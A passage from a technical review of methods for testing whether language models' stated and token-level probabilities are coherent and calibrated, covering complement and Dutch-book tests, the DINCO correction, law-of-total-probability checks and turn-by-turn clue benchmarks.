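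*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It asked Qwen3-4B pairs of yes/no questions in both orders, kept the first answer in the conversation, and used token probabilities to calculate how often the two answers would disagree. In human surveys, that rate is nearly the same in either order. The experiment provides little evidence about order effects in the model's confidence, because Qwen3-4B's answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 question pairs, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Changing which answer label stood for "yes" also altered some of the results. The experiment did not test whether the model's confidence in an answer and in its negation add up to 100%.

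Putting related questions in one prompt can change how coherent a model's probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a stock's return the next day. They measured incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. When each question had its own session, the profit was about 0.2 cents. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced the profit, while pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it. When all 14 questions were in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce.

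The model may have achieved the low figure from a joint prompt just by making its numbers add up, so it might not be coherent if different users asked the questions. Asking the questions together doesn't always lower the error, though. Jev's complement error was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions about an item together or separately.

The tester should ask about a claim and its negation both in separate copies of the conversation and on successive turns, because the two tests measure different things. Say a model gives the claim 80% and the negation 40% in separate copies, but 80% and then 20% on successive turns. The answers add up to 120% in the first test and 100% in the second. The model can keep its answers consistent within a conversation while its confidence still depends on which question comes first.

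To check whether the model is just subtracting its first number from 100%, the tester can plant different first numbers, as in the test for anchoring. If changing 80% to 55% moves the negation from 20% to 45%, the model is following its earlier number. Some movement would be reasonable, since the model may treat its earlier estimate as the result of reasoning it no longer has access to. An exact match across several planted numbers would be hard to explain except as subtraction. The tester should also reverse the order of the questions, because the first number determines the second.

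### Early evidence of incoherence

Research on this predates current models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked for the probabilities of single events and combinations, then checked sums that should be zero, such as

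P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models gave results that differed from zero, so none was coherent. The errors grew the more plus signs outnumbered minus signs, a pattern also seen in human judgment. The larger model in each family did better.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model from psychology. A judge draws N mental samples of an event whose underlying probability is θ, then blends them with a prior centred on 50%. If β is the strength of that prior, the average judgment is

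(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

Under this formula, the judgments for k exclusive answers that cover every case sum to (N + kβ) / (N + 2β). The total is exactly 1 for a claim and its negation (k = 2), but with N = 8 and β = 1 it is 1.1 for three rivals and 1.8 for ten. A model that pulls every probability towards 50% would therefore pass the complement test on average and fail badly on a long list of rivals. Zhu and Griffiths' data could not distinguish this account from one in which random noise corrupts the samples.

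Newer models do much better on simple pairs. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that outward inconsistencies, such as rejecting a bet that the model's own stated probability favours, were much rarer in the most capable models. Frontier models still differ on harder questions. In Potash's test of the law of total probability, coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven of them.

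### Suggestibility and DINCO

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models give high confidence to several incompatible answers because of suggestibility. When a model knows little about a topic, reading a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. For example, it might give 60% confidence to one birth year for an obscure actor and, in another conversation, 60% to a different year.

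They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they generated ten candidate answers, asked the model about each separately, and calculated P(True) from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They then adjusted for duplicates and added the ten values for a total between 0 and 10. They used wrong answers as a rough sign of ignorance. A suggestible model should have higher totals on the questions it got wrong, while a model aware of its ignorance should have lower totals on them because it would doubt every candidate.

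Many questions that the model got wrong had totals near 0, but others had very high totals. Both the mean and the median were higher for questions it got wrong than for questions it got right. The same trend appeared on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, and in biographies.

The result is consistent with suggestibility but could also have another explanation. A model that shifts its estimates towards 50% when unsure, as in the Bayesian Sampler, would also give ten rival answers probabilities with a large total, even if no claim had influenced it. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies how prominently the prompt presents a claim while asking for the same probability.

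Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), assumes that suggestibility multiplies a model's confidence in all rival answers to a question by about the same factor. If the underlying probabilities sum to 1, the sum of the reported confidences is an estimate of that factor, and dividing each confidence by that sum removes the inflation.

The candidates come from the model, so some will overlap. DINCO therefore uses a small classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and gives each rival c two weights. Here c₀ is the model's main answer:

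- **Uniqueness:** u(c) = 1 / Σ P(c′ entails c), summed over the candidates c′, including c itself. Two versions of the same answer get a weight of 1/2 each.
- **Contradiction:** k(c) = the average of the probabilities that c₀ contradicts c and that c contradicts c₀. A rival that is compatible with the main answer gets a weight near 0.

With f for the model's reported confidence, the normalized confidence is

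f(c₀) / max[1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c)]

Suppose a model answers that a museum opened in 1962. In separate prompts, it gives 80% confidence to 1962, 60% to 1958 and 40% to 1965. Dividing each figure by their total, 180%, gives 44% for 1962, 33% for 1958 and 22% for 1965.

Adding two more candidates, "in the year 1958" at 60% and "the early 1960s" at 70%, would raise a plain sum to 3.1 and lower the confidence in 1962 to 26%. With the weights, the two versions of 1958 count for half each and "the early 1960s" has a weight of zero because it is compatible with 1962, so the total stays at 1.8.

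The maximum with 1 in the formula keeps DINCO from raising the model's confidence just because the list is incomplete. If the model gave 50% to 1962 and 10% to each of the other two years, dividing by their sum of 0.7 would raise its confidence in 1962 to 71%. DINCO divides by 1 instead, which leaves the confidence at 50%.

The last step averages the normalized confidence with sampling agreement. If three of five further answers are 1962, agreement is 60% and the final figure is (44% + 60%) / 2 = 52%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two measures because the answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, these were the same answer on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

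The table gives the expected calibration error. The small open models answered TriviaQA questions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered SimpleQA questions. DINCO used five samples and five rival answers, while sampling agreement used ten samples.

| Model | P(True) | Sampling agreement | Normalized P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
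| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Normalizing improved on plain P(True) for every model, and adding sampling agreement usually helped further. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose overconfident agreement scores undid part of the gain when averaged in. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC also rose from 0.817 with P(True) to 0.879 with DINCO, and sampling agreement did not reach DINCO's level even with 100 samples. Without the weights, the error of Qwen3-8B's normalized confidence was 0.358, higher than with no correction.

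Testers without access to log-probabilities should expect weaker results from DINCO. When it relied on percentages that GPT-4.1 wrote, its calibration error was 0.161, better than sampling agreement's, but its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for sampling agreement. DINCO therefore brought the general level of confidence closer to accuracy but was worse at picking out the wrong answers.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also asked for ten guesses and their probabilities in one reply. With Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 0.341, higher than when they asked about the main answer alone. When a model gives all the probabilities together, it can adjust them to sum to 1, which hides the inflated total that DINCO uses as a warning.

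These experiments used single questions. In a conversation where the user has argued for 1958, the model's confidence in that year may be inflated more than its confidence in the others. Normalizing would not correct this, because it divides every confidence by the same factor. Comparing the model's unnormalized confidence in each year before and after the user's message is safer than relying on the normalized figure.

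### Whether two high numbers can be rational

Wang and Stengel-Eskin concede that giving 60% to each of two birth years "may not be strictly irrational". The two prompts differ, and mentioning a year in a question may be evidence for that year. Imel and Qi likewise note that separate calls create separate contexts, so the rules of probability alone don't require the answers to agree.

Arithmetic can support this objection. Suppose a model has no idea which of 40 years is right and gives each a probability of 2.5%. To reach 60% after seeing one year named, it must think that year is 58.5 times as likely to be named if it is right as if it is wrong. This is the ratio for a speaker who names the right year 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 39 wrong years at random. If the model met two such speakers in separate conversations, 60% could be justified in each.

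The fact that someone asked about a claim is evidence for it only if whoever chose the claim knew something about the answer. In a complement test, the tester asks about both the claim and its negation regardless of which is true, so the choice carries no information. The tester can make this explicit, for instance by stating in each prompt that a coin toss decided which version to ask about. If the model's confidences in the two versions still sum to 1.2, the choice of claim no longer justifies the excess over 1.

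Existing results count against the objection as a full explanation. Li and colleagues named all three labels in every prompt and said that exactly one applied, but Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities were still incoherent. Credit for being named would also push sums above 1, but the same model's token-probability readings for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average.

In a real conversation, a user who says "wasn't it 1958?" provides some evidence for that year, so the model's confidence in 1958 may rise. If it does, the model's total confidence in the other years has to fall. The tester can check this by asking about each year in a separate copy of the conversation that includes the user's message.

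### Whether coherence can be demanded of a language model

A more basic objection is that a language model may have no degrees of belief for the rules of probability to govern. Hofweber and colleagues respond by defining a model's degree of belief in a claim as the probability that it assents when asked about the claim, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. On this definition, a model can have degrees of belief that break the complement rule, and it would then be irrational in much the same way as a person with contradictory beliefs. They hold that the rules bind models trained for truthfulness but not models trained only to predict text. They argue that a model meant to be truthful ought to be coherent because, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever the truth is.

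Keeling and Street (2024) are more sceptical in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measures would track such beliefs, because a stated percentage is only one of several the model could have written, and agreement among sampled answers depends on settings the user chooses. They reject dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is very close to Hofweber and colleagues' definition, because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "perhaps". If a model puts 70% on "yes" and 12% on "probably", there is no obvious way to turn both into one degree of belief. Rewording the question also changes the ratio.

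Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers so that they can ask whether a model's hedging matches its degree of belief. That is reasonable for a definition, but it doesn't solve the problem of wording. The results for Qwen3.8-27B favour the sceptics here. Li and colleagues found that its complement sums were too low when they used token probabilities and too high when they used stated ones, so the two measures cannot both be faithful reports of one set of beliefs.

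Even an accurate measurement of a model's confidence would leave the cause of incoherence unclear. Hofweber and colleagues point out that training on contradictory text conflicts with later training for truthfulness. When a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful, or it may be correctly reproducing the contradictions in its training text. Telling these explanations apart would require training a model from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control.

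It is also unclear whose beliefs have to agree. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* examines whether beliefs belong to the base model or to a single running instance of it, among other candidates. To compare these candidates, its experiments let a model reason for a while, split the conversation into branches, and measured how similar the branches' beliefs were. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. If beliefs belong to the instance, two fresh conversations that disagree are more like two people disagreeing than one person contradicting themselves. Copies of one saved conversation are a fairer test because they share everything up to the question. Asking for the confidence number immediately, before their reasoning diverges, makes the test fairer still.

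## Testing larger sets of related questions

Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to each of three possible opening years for a museum, and 50% to the negation of each. It passes every complement test, but its probabilities for the three years add up to 150%. To find errors like this, a tester needs to ask larger sets of related questions and check more of the rules that connect their probabilities.

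### Three further rules

A claim cannot be more likely than anything it entails. If the museum opened in 1962, it opened in the 1960s, so it is inconsistent for a model to give 60% to 1962 and 50% to the 1960s. The rule is easy to satisfy because it only sets a limit. With 1962 at 60%, any figure from 60% to 100% for the 1960s would be acceptable. In Li and colleagues' sets of three labels, one label being right entails that another is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B's token-probability readings broke this limit by more than 5 points in 14.5% of checks, whereas its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 66.5% of pairs.

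The product rule covers conjunctions:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of leaving committee, and a 60% chance of becoming law if it does. Its probability that the bill will do both should be the product, 42%. If it gives 50% instead, the three numbers conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which of them is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a correction that adjusts all three, in this case to about 72%, 64% and 46%. The corrected forecasts get a better total logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), and the gain is the same whether the bill becomes law, fails after committee or never leaves it.

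The law of total probability says that a probability must equal the weighted average over the possible cases:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z runs over a list of cases, exactly one of which holds. In one of Potash's test items, news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge which is which from their records. For one newspaper, the correct probability of being careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is

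0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model that gave 11% and 37% for the two cases but 45% overall would be incoherent whatever its estimate about the newspaper, because the overall figure is an average of the other two and cannot be higher than both.

### Two-step questions

Matta and colleagues tested entailment and the product rule on two-step questions from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions. An invented example is "When did the university in this novelist's birthplace open?" The model has to work out the birthplace and then the year. In the easier version, the prompt supplies the correct birthplace and asks only for the year. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so confidence should not fall when the prompt supplies the first step.

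The main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. It answered each version 16 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This agreement dropped for 31.0% of the questions when the prompt supplied the first step. Five other models, tested on smaller samples, showed the same drop for 14% to 40% of questions, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points. Qwen's agreement also deviated from the product rule by 0.257 on average.

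Stated confidence broke the entailment rule on only 4.9% of questions because the model gave almost every question a confidence near 100%. If it gives 100% for both versions of a question, the entailment rule holds because confidence hasn't fallen, and the product rule holds because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0.

The same stated confidences failed badly on a test that required some of them to be low. For each question, Matta and colleagues added up the confidence that Qwen stated in its different answers. The total should be 1, but it was off by 5.06 on average. On those questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.559, barely better than chance, compared with 0.825 for sampling agreement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports a similar problem in a 7-billion-parameter model, which had near-zero measured incoherence but stated near-maximal confidence on most items. A low violation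 rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how widely the stated confidences vary.

Sampling noise could also account for some of the 31.0%. If a model's long-run agreement were 75% on both versions of a question, 16 answers to each version would still show a fall about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because violations grew when they increased the number of answers from 4 to 16. But they report that check only for paraphrases, not for the two-step questions.

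A fall can also be legitimate. Say the model is 90% confident that the novelist was born in Leeds and 95% confident of when the university in Leeds opened. It should then be about 86% confident in its answer for when the university in the novelist's birthplace opened. If the model is then told that the birthplace was York, where it is less sure of the opening date, its confidence may drop to 40%. This breaks no rule of probability, because the first answer rested on a mistake that has now been corrected. A tester can avoid this problem by asking about fixed claims. "The novelist was born in York and the university in York opened in 1963" cannot be more likely than "The university in York opened in 1963", however confident the model is about the birthplace.

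Even a genuine violation may come from the way confidence is measured, not from the model's beliefs. Sampling agreement measures belief only if the model gives each answer at a rate that matches its confidence in that answer, and a model that is 60% sure of a year might write that year every time. Matta and colleagues propose a partial check: if a reading stays the same when the question is paraphrased but still breaks the rules, the violation probably comes from the beliefs. Sampling agreement fails this check, since it changed by 0.163 on average between paraphrases, so its violations don't settle whether the model's beliefs are incoherent.

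### Inferring a hidden cause

Potash tested the law of total probability on seven models that were current in October 2026. Each item gives the model records, such as the track records of news sources or an inspection log for a faulty pump, and asks it to infer something they do not state. An item with K possible cases requires 1 + 2K questions: one about the outcome, one about the probability of each case, and one about the outcome in each case. The newspaper item requires five. Potash sent each question in a separate call and kept only items with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, because extreme answers pass such tests too easily.

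The score is the gap between the model's direct answer and the weighted average of its other answers, measured in log-odds:

residual = log-odds of direct answer − log-odds of weighted average

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. If a model gives the plant a 36% chance of closing when asked directly, but its other answers imply 30.7%, the residual is the difference in log-odds, −0.575 − (−0.814) = 0.239. When both probabilities are close to one half, a residual of 0.1 means a gap of roughly 2.5 points. The same gap in points produces a larger residual when the probabilities are small. Going from 1% to 2% adds about as much log-odds as going from 33% to 50%.

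Some of the residual may come from the wording of the questions. To measure this, Potash asked a subset of items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…", and estimated the part of the residual that persisted:

persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

r̄ is an item's mean residual over the three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over items. The formula subtracts a third of that variance because that much noise remains after averaging three wordings. A negative value under the root counts as zero.

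Suppose one model's residuals on an item are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and another's are 0.40, −0.30 and 0.20. Both sets have an average size of 0.30. If all items looked like this, the first model's persistent residual would be √(0.09 − 0.0008), or about 0.30. The second model's residuals have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.13, so the value under the square root is 0.01 − 0.043, which is negative. The second model's answers are unstable, but they give no evidence of a contradiction that would persist when the item is reworded.

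| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Wording noise (σ) | Correlation of residual size with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
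| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The persistent residual can exceed the mean size of the errors because it is a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

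The correction distinguishes Gemini from GLM, even though they have the same mean residual. Averaging the answers to several rewordings of each question should remove much of GLM's error but little of Gemini's. A fixed adjustment wouldn't help Gemini either, because its direct answers were too high on some items and too low on others.

Models did well on plain calculations, with mean residuals of at most 0.055. They did worst when the outcome depended on several linked claims and the prompt described the sources only in words. On those items, the mean residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning did not obviously help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

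Simple sums to 1 would have missed nearly all of this. For every model, the median error in those sums was at most 0.02.

That result may depend on the prompt giving the model records to reason from. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 slightly older models for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios that didn't state a success rate. The two chances summed to 110% on average for GPT-5.4, and the models' averages ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 117% for GLM-4.7-flash. The error disappeared when the scenario stated the rate. So the complement test is still worth running, especially on questions that call for a rough judgment.

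Cho and Koshiyama also found that models were less consistent on harder checks. Five of their models rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in only 0–10% of cases. When the same models judged a scenario at four levels of increasingly strong evidence, their probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 27–47% of cases.

### Incoherence as a warning of error

Potash's items have known answers, so accuracy can be measured as well as coherence. In all seven models, incoherent answers were also less accurate. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1.

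Arithmetic guarantees part of this relationship. If the direct answer and the weighted average differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The residual is still useful because a tester can compute it without knowing the truth.

The residual does not show whether the direct answer or the weighted average is more accurate. When the two disagreed strongly, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, no model's weighted average beat its direct answer in more than 49% of cases. A large residual is a good reason to check an answer, but replacing the answer with the weighted average would often make it worse.

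### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

Checking one rule at a time works only if the tester thinks of every rule that applies. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity within linear limits, can check all of them together. It extends the two-ticket Dutch book to any number of claims:

1. List the possible outcomes in enough detail that each one settles every question.
2. Price a one-dollar ticket on each claim at the model's probability for it. A bettor may buy or sell any fraction of a ticket, with total stakes of at most one dollar.
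3. Write the bettor's gain in each outcome as a sum over the stakes.
4. Let the solver choose the stakes that make the smallest of these gains as large as possible.

De Finetti's theorem implies that the probabilities are coherent if the best guaranteed gain is zero. Andrews stresses that no further test of the same answers could then find a violation, but asking more questions could still reveal one.

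Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total 0.7833. In the solver's solution, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return falls in either narrow range, the payments in and out cancel. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. In both cases the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

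The guaranteed profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. It equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make them coherent, where size means the largest change to any single probability. Here, raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.011 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.011 makes the two narrow probabilities add up to the wide one.

The method becomes impractical when the questions allow too many outcomes. Ten logically independent claims have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, and thirty have more than a billion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method handles every large case quickly. Splitting the claims into small groups keeps the work manageable but can hide errors. For example, if a model gives each of the museum's three possible opening years a 50% probability, any two pass the check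 because they total 100%, but all three total 150% and fail.

### Stock forecasts and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, their 14 questions about a stock's next-day return. They gave each model 60 days of the stock's past returns and used 100 combinations of stock and date.

The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a set of the Mistral model's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one probability by 20 points on average. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones were usually more accurate (rank correlation of 0.91).

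The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs helped only modestly, so its incoherence was not mainly random. Adding questions that each involved both of two stocks raised the profit by about 0.24 cents. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets with tighter logical links between questions gave higher profits, by 0.1 cents for two stocks and 0.2 cents for two days.

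Irrelevant details had a much larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and some notes increased incoherence about tenfold. A remark that the person felt optimistic about the stock and an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70% caused the largest increases. Even mentioning that the person had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, significantly increased incoherence.

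An irrelevant note could shift a model's forecasts and still leave them coherent, if the shifts were compatible. A number in the prompt may make the forecasts incoherent by moving every answer towards that number. Suppose a model would give 20% to an event and 80% to its complement. If a mention of 70% moves each answer halfway towards 70%, the answers become 45% and 75%, which total 120% instead of 100%.

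Relevant information can also make a model's answers less coherent. Naming the company increased the guaranteed profit slightly, and adding a news headline increased it considerably. Users often supply both kinds of detail, so a tester should compare coherence before and after a user does so, even when the model's average confidence has not changed.

### Using the questions in a conversation

Matta and colleagues, Potash, and Andrews and Sarkar (in their main tests) asked related questions in separate calls. Their question sets can be used in a multi-turn test, but their results do not show what happens when a model can see its earlier answers or when a user responds to them.

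In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the probabilities that three models gave in separate chats with those they gave in a single chat, using 30 forecasting scenarios. They tested whether the probabilities added up correctly, obeyed the entailment rule, and stayed the same when a question described the same event differently. With separate chats, more than half of the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate was 10%, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one scenario. Filbry and colleagues conclude that access to its earlier judgments seems to be enough for a model to keep its answers consistent. They did not test how an objection or a new document would affect that consistency.

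Greater consistency within one context can also come with a poorer fit to the evidence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave six models a few observations and asked them for unknown values, either one at a time or jointly. In the joint answers, later values built on earlier ones. These answers agreed better with one another but fitted the observations less well. In a conversation, a model's later probabilities could similarly build on an early mistake and still get a good coherence score.

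To test coherence at a given turn, the tester should ask each question in the set in its own throwaway copy of the conversation and run the linear program on those answers alone, because mixing answers from different turns would count legitimate learning as incoherence. The number of calls grows quickly. The newspaper item takes five calls per turn, or 15 if each question is asked in three wordings.

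The tester can also use the questions about individual cases to check how the model updates on new information. Suppose the model gives the plant an 11% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful. The tester can have the user report at the next turn that the newspaper is careful, and the model's new probability should then be close to 11%.

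## Testing confidence as evidence arrives turn by turn

A tester who knows the right answers can check a model's calibration as evidence arrives by revealing the evidence one piece at a time and measuring the model's confidence after each piece. In January 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues published a benchmark for doing this.

### Dialogues made of clues

Two of the benchmark's four datasets are guessing games. In 20Q the secret is a thing, such as a television, and the clues are answers to yes/no questions. In GUESS the secret is a city and the questions are open. Two language models playing freely would waste some turns on useless questions, so Zhang and colleagues gave the model that knows the secret control over the clues:

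1. The Hinter, which knows the secret, gives a clue that helps without giving the answer away.
2. The Guesser names its best guess and reports whether other answers still fit.
3. The game ends when the Guesser is right and reports that nothing else fits. Games that never reach this point are left out of the dataset.

This produced 1,848 turns about 226 secrets for 20Q and 1,625 turns about 223 cities for GUESS, or seven to eight turns per game. In one GUESS game, the first four clues are that the city is in Asia, is inland, has a tropical climate and is in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, but many other cities also fit these clues.

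The other two datasets, GRACE and TRICKME, already existed. They use questions in the style of quizbowl, a quiz in which the clues go from obscure to obvious. Even the first clues fit only one answer, but they are too hard for most players. TRICKME's question writers also designed their questions to make computer models give confident wrong answers.

At each turn, the tested models receive the clues so far and a request to guess; they do not choose the questions. The prompt omits their earlier guesses and confidences, so the benchmark cannot detect anchoring on an earlier number. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), open models from 2024. Each model answered once per turn, and the researchers then measured confidence in that answer in five ways: stated confidence, stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning, sampling agreement, P(True) and P(Sufficient).

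### InfoECE and Kendall's tau

Because games differ in length, the benchmark places each turn by how far through its game it comes. Turn 2 of a four-turn game and turn 4 of an eight-turn game are both at level 0.5. The information-level calibration error, or InfoECE, compares average confidence with accuracy at each of B levels:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model's average confidence is 60%, 70% and 90% at three levels, and its accuracy is 20%, 50% and 80%. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the InfoECE is 0.7 / 3 = 0.23.

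Kendall's tau measures whether confidence rises during a dialogue. It looks at every pair of turns and counts the pairs in which the later confidence is higher and those in which it is lower:

tau = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

Confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 make six pairs. Confidence falls in only one of them, from 0.7 to 0.6, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A score of 1 means confidence rose at every turn. Ties add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so a model that states 95% at every turn scores 0. Stated confidence takes few distinct values, which puts it at a disadvantage against confidence computed from token probabilities.

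### Asking whether the clues single out the answer

Zhang and colleagues introduced P(Sufficient) for games in which a guess can be right by luck. The prompt contains the clues, the model's guess and a question about whether the clues are enough to conclude that the answer is exactly that guess. Option A is yes, and option B is that the clues are too few, allow other answers or contradict the guess. P(Sufficient) is the probability the model assigns to A. After the four clues above, a model that happened to guess Bogor should give a low P(Sufficient), because the clues fit many other cities.

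The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. InfoECE is in percentage points.

| Reading | InfoECE, 20Q | InfoECE, GUESS | InfoECE, GRACE | InfoECE, TRICKME | Tau, GUESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 59.6 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 47.5 | 0.17 |
| Sampling agreement | 33.0 | 56.9 | 15.9 | 19.9 | 0.03 |
| P(True) | 67.8 | 80.0 | 37.0 | 35.6 | 0.03 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13.1 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 23.2 | 0.82 |
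| Accuracy (%) | 33.9 | 18.6 | 48.3 | 53.8 | |

Letting the model reason before it stated a number did not fix its overconfidence on the guessing games. (The published InfoECE values for that reading on GRACE and TRICKME, 96.0 and 81.0, look like errors. Gaps that large don't fit with accuracy near 50% and confidence that rose as the clues came in.)

Llama 3.1 70B is the most favourable case for P(Sufficient). Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, P(Sufficient) had the lowest InfoECE in nine, sampling agreement in five and P(True) in two. For Qwen2.5-72B on 20Q, P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 45.9, slightly worse than P(True) at 42.1. P(Sufficient) had the highest tau in eight of the 16 combinations, but in only one of the eight combinations that used a Qwen model.

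These tau values measure the trend in the model's confidence in its current guess, which can be a different city at each turn. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured confidence in the correct answer at every turn, which is closer to tracking the probability of one claim. On GUESS with Llama 3.1 70B, tau rose to 0.63 for sampling agreement, 0.26 for P(True) and 0.87 for P(Sufficient), but dropped to −0.11 for stated confidence. The model's stated confidence in the correct city fell slightly more often than it rose as the clues narrowed the options.

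### Problems with the scores

InfoECE averages confidence over all answers at a level before comparing it with accuracy, so overconfidence and underconfidence at the same level cancel out. If half the answers at a level are right, and the model gives 90% confidence to every wrong answer and 10% to every right one, its average confidence is 50% and the gap is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues measure calibration error at a fixed turn in dialogues with persuasion. Their metric groups answers by confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy, so it would expose this failure.

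A low InfoECE is also easy to get when most guesses are wrong. A constant reading of 0% would have an InfoECE about equal to the model's overall accuracy. On GUESS, that would be 14.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 18.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, 12.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. Of the readings compared on GUESS, only P(Sufficient) for Llama 3.1 70B had a lower InfoECE than this uninformative constant. Testers should include the constant as a baseline and also report AUROC or the Brier score at each level.

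Keeping only the games that ended in success makes rising confidence look better justified than it is. Suppose a model is 80% confident at the last level and right in 80% of the games in the dataset. If the builders had discarded one in five of the original games because the clues never led to the answer, and the model would have been equally confident but always wrong in those, its accuracy over all games would be 64%. In real conversations, evidence often piles up without settling the question. The discarded games would show whether a model stays unsure when that happens.

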